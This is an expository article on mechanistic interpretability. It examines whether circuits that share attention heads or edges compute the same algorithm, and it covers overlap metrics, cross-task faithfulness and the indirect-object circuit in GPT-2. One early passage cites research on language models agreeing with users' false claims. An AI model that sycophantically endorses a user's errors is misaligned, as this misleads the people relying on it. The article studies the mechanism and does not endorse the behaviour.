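# Whether Matching Circuit Structure Implies Matching Computation in Neural Networks

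## What is a circuit, and when do two circuits compute the same thing?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, in enough detail that a person could write the procedure down. They usually study circuits. A circuit is a small subgraph of the network's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on one task. The easiest way to compare circuits for two tasks, or for one task in two networks, is to count the parts they share. When most of the parts match, researchers usually conclude that both circuits implement the same algorithm.

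A recent example is Pandey (2026), *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which studies the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistake. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve models once by how much each head's output changes when a user's stated belief goes from correct to wrong, and once by how much it changes between true and false statements when no user is involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared on both lists, with a median of 67%. Pandey concluded that the two tasks share a circuit, based on this overlap and on tests of the connections between the heads. Pandey concedes that a coincidence of rankings could also produce such an overlap.

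The concession is a fair one. A shared head is weaker evidence than it sounds, and the reason lies in how a head works.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Circuit research mostly describes the inside of a transformer as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. Each token position has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and runs through all the layers to the output. The network's components read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks transform the information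 at a single position.

Everything enters the stream by addition, so the input to any component is the sum of the original encoding and all earlier outputs. Any earlier component can therefore influence any later one, even many layers on, and each such connection counts as an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the field's usual test model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges.

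An edge means only that the later component could read what the earlier one wrote. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a head often works in only 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. Two circuits may share an edge on the diagram but carry quite different information along it.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

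Elhage and colleagues split each head into two parts. Leaving out some scaling details, the output of a head at position *i* is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K\, x)$$

where *x_j* is the residual-stream vector at position *j* and *A_ij* is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The product of *W_Q* and *W_K*, the QK part, determines where the head looks. The product of *W_O* and *W_V*, the OV part, determines what it copies onward from the place it looks at.

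All four matrices stay fixed once training ends, but the QK part computes a new attention pattern for every sentence. A head whose OV part copies names therefore raises the logit of "Mary" when it attends to "Mary" and the logit of "John" when it attends to "John". Elhage and colleagues isolate this effect with a thought experiment on a one-layer model that has attention heads and no MLP blocks. They imagine running the model, recording the attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinear dependence on the input came from the attention patterns.

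The split produces characteristic mistakes. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies from "keep" does not depend on which word attends to "keep".

In deeper models, the vector that a head reads already contains the outputs of earlier heads. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's queries (what the later head searches for), its keys (what each position offers to the search) or its values (the material for copying). Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In the first two, the earlier head's output changes which word the later head attends to, even though the later head's weights stay the same. So if the same head appears in two circuits, we know that both use that head's weights, but not where the head attended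 in each case, what it copied, or how later components used the result.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

To decide whether a head belongs to a circuit, researchers start with a measure of how well the model performs a task. One of Hanna and colleagues' examples is the opening "The keys on the cabinet", which a model that has learned English grammar continues with "are". If the opening has "key" instead of "keys", the model should continue with "is". A convenient measure of performance is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is".

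To ablate a component is to remove its contribution and measure how that number changes. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero may be a value that the rest of the network never receives in ordinary use, so performance can collapse even if the component carried no relevant information. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs is less disruptive, because this removes what varies from sentence to sentence and keeps what is constant.

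Activation patching is more targeted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three passes through the model: a clean run on "keys", a corrupted run on "key", and a third run in which one component takes its value from the other sentence and everything after it is computed as normal. If putting one head's "key" value into the "keys" run moves the measure towards "is", then what that head carried in the clean run was needed to produce "are". The opposite swap puts the head's clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether that one head is enough to bring "are" back.

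Faithfulness applies the same idea to a whole circuit. Researchers leave the circuit's edges unchanged, give every other edge its value from the corrupted sentence, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Hanna and colleagues rescale the result so that 1 means the full model's performance and 0 means its performance on corrupted inputs. In a made-up example, if the model scores 0.6 on clean sentences and −0.5 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 0.49 has a faithfulness of (0.49 + 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.5), or 0.9.

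The search for a faithful circuit can go several ways.

- Manual path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*, starts at the output and works backwards, swapping values along chosen paths to find which earlier heads feed the parts already on the map.
- ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates that walk and deletes every edge whose removal shifts the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold.
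- EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), from Hanna and colleagues, skips the individual swaps and estimates the effect of all of them together from gradients, averaged over several blends of the clean and the corrupted input.

The circuit found for a task depends heavily on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran EAP-IG and a second scoring method, relevance patching, on the same tasks in the same models. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared on average 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. In these results, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, which is a reason for caution when comparing circuits from different papers by counting the attention heads they share.

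High faithfulness also doesn't single out one circuit. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a model contains two identical, separate subcircuits and succeeds if either one does. Each subcircuit is perfectly faithful alone, so two research teams could each find a different one, report zero overlap, and both be right about the model.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" on 99.3% of such sentences. Wang and colleagues credit it with a three-step algorithm:

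1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They traced this to 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Head type | Acts at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | Copies information about "John" one position along |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | Writes the position of the earlier "John", a sign that the name is a repeat |
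| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Supplies the same signal, with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Changes the queries of the name movers so that they attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies from head to head | Copies the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

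The evidence for these roles varies in strength, but it is good for the name movers. Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors for various names by each name mover's OV matrix, which simulates the head attending perfectly to that name. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads are a clear case of Q-composition, because when they patched the path from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention shifted back towards "John".

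Induction heads were already known from other work to continue repeated sequences. After seeing A followed by B, they raise the logit of B when A appears again. In the IOI circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not establish how that works. Finding the same induction heads in a sequence-copying circuit and in the IOI circuit would therefore be weak grounds for concluding that the two circuits share an algorithm.

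On average the full model scores the right name 3.56 logits above the wrong one, and the circuit alone reaches 87% of that gap, but there are reasons for caution. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the model's score, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger one. Ablating all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. When Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the model, the two responded alike if the heads were chosen at random or by class. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads where the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits, nearly the whole 3.56-logit gap. The account also covers only attention heads. GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the MLP blocks after its first layer, and Wang and colleagues left the role of those blocks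 for later work.

### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

"The same computation" can mean at least three things: the same behaviour, the same algorithm, or the same implementation. Sorting shows the difference. Given the list [3, 1, 2], insertion sort builds up a sorted list one item at a time, starting with 3, putting 1 in front of it, then putting 2 between them. Merge sort splits the list into [3] and [1, 2], sorts each piece, and merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both return [1, 2, 3], and their behaviour is the same because their outputs match for any input. They are still different algorithms, and on a thousand items in reverse order, insertion sort makes about half a million comparisons while merge sort makes fewer than ten thousand. Merge sort written in Python and in C is one algorithm with two implementations.

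Computer scientists have tried to make the middle notion precise, with little success. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) explains why neither identical outputs nor identical code is the right test. Requiring only identical outputs would make a fast method for finding the lowest-weight network of links connecting a set of points the same algorithm as a brute-force search, while requiring identical code would mean that adding a comment creates a new algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in an earlier paper with the same title, argue that no precise equivalence relation captures the intuitive idea, and describe pairs of programs where reasonable people can disagree about whether the algorithm is the same. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* proposes rules for grouping programs into algorithms, and calls the choice of rules subjective.

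The same problem arises in neural networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and then check it. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because ten different numbers from 1 to 10 must include all ten. For each procedure, Sun and Toneva produced 100 transformers with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy. Two networks from the same hundred implement the same algorithm differently, while a network that sorts and one that looks for duplicates have little in common except their answers.

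Whether the four sorting procedures count as one algorithm or four depends on the level of description. One procedure checks that neighbouring numbers in the sorted list all differ by the same amount, and another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. Sun and Toneva count four algorithms. Someone who only wanted to know whether a network sorts would count one, and neither is mistaken.

The choice cannot be skipped. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level of description is allowed, two networks that give the same outputs on a task always qualify as running the same algorithm. Part of the proof is almost a joke: describe each network as a single box that takes the input and returns the output, and the two descriptions coincide. A claim that two circuits run the same algorithm therefore has content only once somebody has said which intermediate steps the algorithm has. (Causal abstraction,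 the formal theory of when a simple algorithm describes a network, also starts from a chosen set of variables.)

The IOI circuit has such levels too. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position in the sentence to avoid. The position signal had the greater effect. A network that relied on the name signal alone would match GPT-2 small at the level of the three steps above, but it would differ one level down and could fail on different sentences.

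### Four ways overlap and computation can combine

With a level of description fixed, overlap and computation can agree or disagree in either direction.

| | Same computation | Different computation |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap** | The inference from structure holds | Shared heads look elsewhere, carry other content, or feed parts that use it differently |
| **Low overlap** | Redundant heads do the same job, or the search kept one of several equivalent routes | Separate parts follow separate rules |

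Pandey's study has candidates for both cells of the top row. Agreement with a user's false claim and plain false statements shared more than a list of heads. Across 275 edges in Gemma-2-2B, the edges' effects on one task correlated at 0.993 with their effects on the other. This is much better evidence than a count of shared heads, although it shows that the same connections matter to the same degree and reveals less about what they carry. Agreement on matters of opinion, where no fact is at stake, also used many of the same heads, but the direction in the residual stream that separated agreeing from disagreeing was almost perpendicular to the one that separates true statements from false. Pandey concludes that sharing heads and sharing directions are logically independent. Whether the opinion case counts as a different algorithm again depends on the level of description, since "detect a condition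 and write a flag" would cover both.

A program with an if-statement can take different branches on different inputs, even though its code stays the same. Similarly, two circuits in the same network that share an attention head share its weights exactly, but those weights may do different things on the two tasks' inputs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for one simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others, and the researchers found no reliable evidence of different computations. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different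 groups of components for the two rules, and in those six the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

A single pair of circuits can also match in some ways and differ in others. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, compared how the model CodeLlama-13B handles "the peach is in Box 1" and "put the watch into Box 1" when it must later list what Box 1 contains. Both circuits have four groups of heads with parallel roles. The circuits shared the most heads in the last group, which raises the logit of the right object. They shared few heads in the first group, which ties objects to boxes, yet that group was the most interchangeable when Tang and colleagues patched one group at a time from one circuit into the other.

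## How is overlap measured, and what does it predict?

The CodeLlama-13B case, where a count of shared heads would have been misleading, could be a fluke. To find out how far to trust structural overlap in general, researchers need a way to count the parts that circuits share and a separate test of whether each circuit can perform the other's task. The choices they make in designing either measure can change the conclusion.

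### Counting shared parts

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), or the Jaccard index. It divides the number of parts that are in both circuits by the number that are in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. IoU penalises differences in size, however. If one circuit is five times as large as the other, their IoU cannot exceed 0.2, even if the large circuit contains the whole of the small one. Intersection over minimum (IoM), which statisticians call the overlap coefficient, avoids this by dividing by the size of the smaller circuit:

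$$\mathrm{IoM}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

In a made-up example, a circuit of 20 components sits entirely inside a circuit of 100. Two other circuits have 60 components each and share 20.

| Pair | Shared | IoU | IoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 components inside 100 | 20 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 20/20 = 1.00 |
| 60 components and 60 components | 20 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 20/60 = 0.33 |

The two pairs have the same IoU, but the first pair has the highest possible IoM. IoM is better for testing whether one task reuses all the parts of another, and IoU is better for testing whether two tasks use the same parts overall.

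Some circuits are nested. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer of about 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others.

Overlap can be measured over components or edges, and the two results may differ. Suppose one circuit runs from head A to head B to head C, and in another, A and B both feed C directly. The circuits have the same three heads, so their component IoU is 1. They share only one of their three distinct edges, the one from B to C, so their edge IoU is 0.33.

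### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two circuits will usually share something even if their parts are picked at random. If a model has *N* components, random circuits of *n* and *K* components will share *nK/N* of them on average. The probability that they share exactly *k* follows the hypergeometric distribution, the same one that gives the odds of drawing a certain number of aces in a hand of cards:

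$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Adding up the probabilities for *k* and every larger number gives the chance of an overlap at least that big.

Both pairs in the table have an IoU of 0.20. GPT-2 small has 156 components (144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks), so two random circuits of 60 components would share about 23, and the second pair overlaps slightly less than that. Random circuits of 20 and 100 components would share about 13. In the other pair, the larger circuit contains all 20 components of the smaller one, which has a probability below one in ten thousand for random circuits.

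Chance produces much less overlap in edges, because there are so many of them. Two circuits of 300 edges each, drawn at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491, would share fewer than three on average, for an IoU of about 0.005. Hanna and colleagues found that edge IoU between most pairs of tasks in this model was often between 0.05 and 0.15, ten to thirty times the chance level.

Any two circuits are likely to overlap more than chance, though, because circuits have to connect the input to the output and some components are useful for almost any text. A more demanding baseline is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks, found by the same method in the same model.

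### Running a circuit on another task

Hanna and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2024, which is to run one task's circuit on the other task. They call the result cross-task faithfulness. Only the list of edges carries over, and both the clean and the corrupted prompts come from the new task. The scale is the same as for ordinary faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where *m* is the circuit's performance on the new task, *b* is the full model's performance on clean prompts and *b′* is its performance on corrupted ones.

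IoU is symmetric, so it gives one number per pair of circuits. Cross-task faithfulness gives two, because each circuit is tested on the other's task. If a large circuit contains a small one, it has all the edges that the small circuit's task needs and will usually do well on that task, but the small circuit may lack most of what the large circuit's task needs.

Faithfulness scores are hard to compare across tasks, because zero and one mean different things on each. In the Capital–Country task, the model should continue "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". The corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia, and performance is the logit of the right country minus the logit of the other one. GPT-2 small averages 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. A circuit that gives both countries equal logits has a logit difference of 0, and so a faithfulness of 6.72/12.84, or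 0.52. In Hanna and colleagues' version of IOI, the full model gives the two names about equal logits on the corrupted prompt, so a circuit that gives them equal logits scores about 0. A faithfulness of 0.5 therefore means half the full model's performance on IOI, but almost no preference between the two countries on Capital–Country.

An overlap score, high or low, can't establish whether two circuits use the same algorithm, because shared edges may carry different information and a network can implement the same procedure in two separate places.

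### Does overlap predict cross-task faithfulness?

Hanna and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of the two measures, on nine tasks in GPT-2 small. They included three close variants of other tasks because otherwise there might have been no pairs of circuits that worked on each other's tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with faithfulness of at least 0.85, then ran it on every other task.

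Overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness, at 0.86 when measured by components and 0.83 when measured by edges. Component overlap alone accounted for 74% of the variation in faithfulness. But much of this comes from easy cases. Most pairs of tasks had little overlap and almost no cross-task faithfulness, while near-duplicate tasks, which are predictably similar in their circuits, had plenty of both.

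The correlation helps little in the middle of the range. The circuits for Capital–Country and Hypernymy (naming a thing's category, as in "diamonds, and other gems") had a component IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on Capital–Country, while the Capital–Country circuit scored only 0.2 on Hypernymy. IoU is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both scores alone. Hanna and colleagues attribute the difference to the Hypernymy circuit being much larger than the others.

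The scale also accounts for some of the gap. A score of 0.61 on Capital–Country corresponds to a logit difference of at most about 1.1, compared with 6.12 for the full model, so the Hypernymy circuit performed poorly at naming countries. A circuit that favored neither correct nor incorrect answers would score about 0.25 on Hypernymy, so the Capital–Country circuit failed at that task with its score of 0.2.

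Two variants of the Greater-Than task provide a clearer example. In the original task, the model completes a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues also tested a version about prices and one with a rising sequence of numbers. The circuits for these two versions had an IoU of 0.64, only slightly above the 0.58 for Capital–Country and Hypernymy, yet each circuit worked well on the other's task.

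One possible fix is a directional measure of overlap, such as recall, the share of one circuit's parts that the other circuit contains. When Hanna and colleagues tried recall, it reflected how much of the other circuits Hypernymy's large circuit covered, but it also introduced new errors, such as overstating the similarity between Hypernymy and the Greater-Than tasks.

Overlap counts every shared part equally, though some parts matter far more than others. The edge from the input to the first MLP block, for example, is often crucial in GPT-2 small. EAP, the predecessor of EAP-IG, takes the gradient only at the clean input, and it missed this edge in a subject–verb agreement circuit. At 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the one from activation patching than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the components in the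 manually found circuit had a faithfulness of zero, so two circuits for the same task can share nearly all their components even when one of them doesn't work.

### A closer look at string editing

Mondorf and colleagues studied string-editing tasks, which are useful here because the correct procedure for each task is known exactly. They looked for circuits of individual neurons, using a method that learns which neurons can be replaced with their average values. Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends, and shifting its first symbol to the end overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and an IoM of about 0.60.

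These three circuits were not the best at each other's tasks, although one might expect them to be. The swap circuit got 27% of reversals right and 7% of shifts. The reverse circuit got 1% of swaps right and no shifts. The circuit for repeating a string twice got 90% right on copying, which makes sense because a repeated string begins with a copy, but nobody could have predicted this from the IoU values.

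The choice of score mattered here too. Swapping the ends of "A B C D E" gives "E B C D A", which leaves the middle three symbols where they were, so a circuit that only copies will get most of a long swap right. Faithfulness here is on a different scale, based on how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. The copy circuit's faithfulness on swaps was 0.64 averaged over all output symbols, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers.

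The values given to the excluded neurons may have affected all of these results. When Mondorf and colleagues ran a circuit on a new task, they set those neurons to their average values from the circuit's original task. Those averages may carry information about which task to do, and so keep the circuit behaving as it did on the original task. Hanna and colleagues' version of the test avoids this by taking the replacement values from the new task's prompts.

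### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani ablated a task's circuit, left the rest of the model intact, and measured how much performance fell. If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should hurt performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

They tested this on addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

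With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. The components in the EAP-IG circuits were important for both addition and science questions. Ablating them reduced accuracy far more than ablating random components of the same number and type, and the difference averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy.

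Most of the shared components were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, as heads often do when they have little effect. The other two attended to relevant words regardless of the task.

In Gemma 2 2B, a high overlap was almost guaranteed. The model has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. Each prompt's circuit was limited to 24 components, and 20 to 24 of those that EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks, depending on the task. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from the same 26 share at least 22, so their IoU is at least about 0.85 regardless of which tasks are compared.

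This also helps to explain why changing the search method altered a circuit more than changing the task did (an average IoU of 0.23 against 0.56). The methods favour different kinds of component. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks made up 95% of the EAP-IG circuit but 19% of the relevance patching circuit. An IoU of 0.5 between two published circuits could therefore be high or low, depending on the methods used to find them.

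Li and Subramani tested whether the components unique to each task's circuit distinguish the tasks by ablating them separately. For most tasks, this harmed performance on the other tasks at least as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

### Components and neurons give opposite answers

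Li and Subramani got different results when they repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons each. The figures below are for EAP-IG.

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit rather than another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
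| Overlap between circuits for different tasks | 0.56 on average | Near zero, except between the two ARC tasks |

Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but they vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Component circuits barely distinguish one task from another, though they are stable across prompts. Both results can hold because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so addition and Boolean logic can depend on the same block while using different neurons in it. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced ablated values with averages instead of zeros, so the contrast isn't caused by zero ablation being a crude method.

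The low consistency of neuron circuits is a serious problem for the view that neurons, rather than components, are the right unit. If only 4% of what matters for one prompt recurs in the task's circuit, that circuit is a poor description of how the model does the task.

For IOI, for example, Li and Subramani also built circuits in Gemma-2-2B out of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features for each prompt made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from prompt to prompt. If so, two tasks with the same template could have similar feature circuits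 even if the model computes their answers differently.

Several earlier studies, including one on the reuse of the IOI circuit, took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. These results weaken that argument, because if unrelated tasks share about as much, the overlap needs another explanation. However, all five of Li and Subramani's models are small by current standards, and larger models may have the capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific.

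### When circuits share little

Counting edges rather than components usually gives much lower overlap, so real similarities may go unnoticed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked in language models for a split like the one some neuroscientists see in the human brain between regions for language and regions for reasoning and knowledge. Using models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared five formal tasks, which cover grammar and vocabulary, with five functional tasks, such as IOI, recalling capitals, and tracking objects in boxes.

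Edge overlap showed little sign of a split between formal and functional tasks. The median IoU was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Nearly all of these overlaps were above chance, but this is again not very informative, because every MLP block in a model appeared in every one of its circuits. Differences in circuit size also limited the IoU. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the one for a question about coloured objects contained 3.00%. At those sizes, their IoU could not exceed about 0.24, even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one.

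Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when circuits from one group were tested on tasks from the other. Clustering tasks by which circuits worked on them put all the formal tasks together, which clustering by IoU had not done. The pattern was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

This is decent evidence that formal tasks share something that IoU does not detect. But with a median of 0.11, a typical circuit for one formal task recovers about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so whatever the tasks share is far from a common algorithm.

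Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, narrowed the comparison to language and arithmetic and controlled for the wording of the prompts. One task asks for the answer to "2 * 1 + 3", a second asks for the answer to the same expression written in words, and a third asks the model to write the expression out in words without calculating it. The first and second tasks had the most similar circuits, even though the first and third both use digits in the prompt. Across five models, the circuits depended more on what the model had to do than on whether the prompt used digits or words.

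The harder test compared parsing in arithmetic with parsing in sentences. To find the first step in "6 + 2 * 5", a model has to recognise that 2 and 5 belong together, much as "many" and "students" do in "many students study". Linguists have long debated whether the two abilities have a common basis. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sentence-parsing circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on arithmetic parsing, and the arithmetic-parsing circuit had a faithfulness of 0.26 on sentence parsing. Kisako and colleagues found no clear evidence of a shared circuit. They suggest that models may not parse sums before solving them, in which case the two tasks would have little in common.

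They nevertheless think that low IoU is not enough to show that two mechanisms are independent. Some pairs of circuits worked better on each other's tasks than their overlap suggested, perhaps because a few shared edges accounted for much of the performance.

### What inflates cross-task faithfulness?

Cross-task faithfulness is a better guide than IoU in most of these studies, but it has biases, including one toward large circuits. The full model is a perfectly faithful circuit for every task, and a circuit gets closer to the full model as it grows. The largest of Mondorf and colleagues' ten circuits kept 39% of the neurons and did consistently well on all the tasks that involve two strings.

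Fixing circuit size in advance can exaggerate how well one task's circuit performs another task. Kisako and colleagues first built each task's circuit from the top 2.5% of edges. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for writing out sums in words scored 0.48 on calculating them, not far below the calculation circuit's 0.60. This apparent ability to calculate shrank when they instead used the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task. The larger circuit had probably included edges that writing out sums does not need.

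A circuit can also score higher on cross-task faithfulness by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the subject–verb agreement circuit had a faithfulness of 1.60 on its own task. It favored the right verb more strongly than the full model did, most likely because it lacked edges that weaken this effect. This is a defect if the aim is to describe what the model does, even though the high score looks like success. Hanna and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2025. Their circuit search ranks edges by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts, but a circuit found on one task may still lack the edges that hurt performance on another.

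Researchers often divide each score by that of the task's own circuit to make tasks comparable, but this adds another distortion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic-parsing circuit reached only 0.51 on its own task. The subject–verb agreement circuit scored 0.40 on the same task, so after division it appears 78% as good as the arithmetic circuit. More likely, 0.40 is close to what a circuit that favors neither answer would score, because the clean and corrupted prompts are nearly mirror images. Kisako and colleagues had also scored only the first token of the answer, the "2" in "2 * 5". When they scored the whole answer in Qwen3-8B, the grammar circuits did worse.

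In principle, weighting each edge by its importance would avoid the worst faults of simple counting without running one circuit on another's task. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues urged researchers in 2024 to publish their edge scores. In pilot experiments for the 2025 study, however, weighted measures gave nearly the same similarity for every pair of circuits, probably because EAP-IG is better at ranking edges than at estimating the size of their effects.

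## Does the indirect-object circuit run the same algorithm in every setting?

Averages over many pairs of tasks reveal little about whether two particular circuits compute the same thing. To find out, researchers have to examine what each head does in each setting, and they have done this more for the IOI circuit than for any other. When they changed the task, the wording of the prompts or the language, the model used mostly the same heads, but the three-step algorithm (find the names, discard any that occurs twice, output the one that remains) carried over less reliably. The algorithm also doesn't correctly describe what GPT-2 small does when both names occur twice.

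### From names to colours

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one worked example, then lists three new objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. They first confirmed that it has an IOI circuit with the same classes of heads as GPT-2 small's, then used path patching to find a circuit for Colored Objects.

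The search kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads in total and shared 25 of them, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.78. Four heads appeared only in the IOI circuit and three only in the other circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

Circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped much less. Of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's Greater-Than circuit, four were also in the Colored Objects circuit and three in the IOI circuit. This partly answers the doubt that Li and Subramani's results cast on such overlaps. The overlaps in their results came mostly from MLP blocks, whereas the 78% counts only attention heads. Merullo and colleagues concede that there is no settled rule for which heads belong to a circuit, so the exact percentage should not be given much weight.

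The roles of the heads are more informative than the count.

| Heads | In IOI | In Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction | Detect the repeated name | Detect the repeated object |
| Inhibition | Steer the movers away from the repeated name | Active, but no help |
| Content gatherer | Not in the circuit | Steer the movers towards the right colour |
| Mover | Copy the remaining name | Copy a colour |
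| Negative mover | Lowers the logit of the repeated name | Mostly idle |

There is good evidence that the mover heads do the same job in both tasks. The more a main mover head attended to a word, the more strongly its output favoured that word, for names in one task and colours in the other. At the start of the circuit, many of the same duplicate token and induction heads mattered for both tasks. Tests on random repeating sequences confirmed that these heads respond to repetition itself.

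The circuits for the two tasks differ in the middle. In IOI, the model has to avoid the repeated word. In Colored Objects, the question repeats an object's name, and the model has to give that object's colour. The content gatherer heads carry information about that object from the question to the end of the prompt. When Merullo and colleagues stopped those heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers made no difference.

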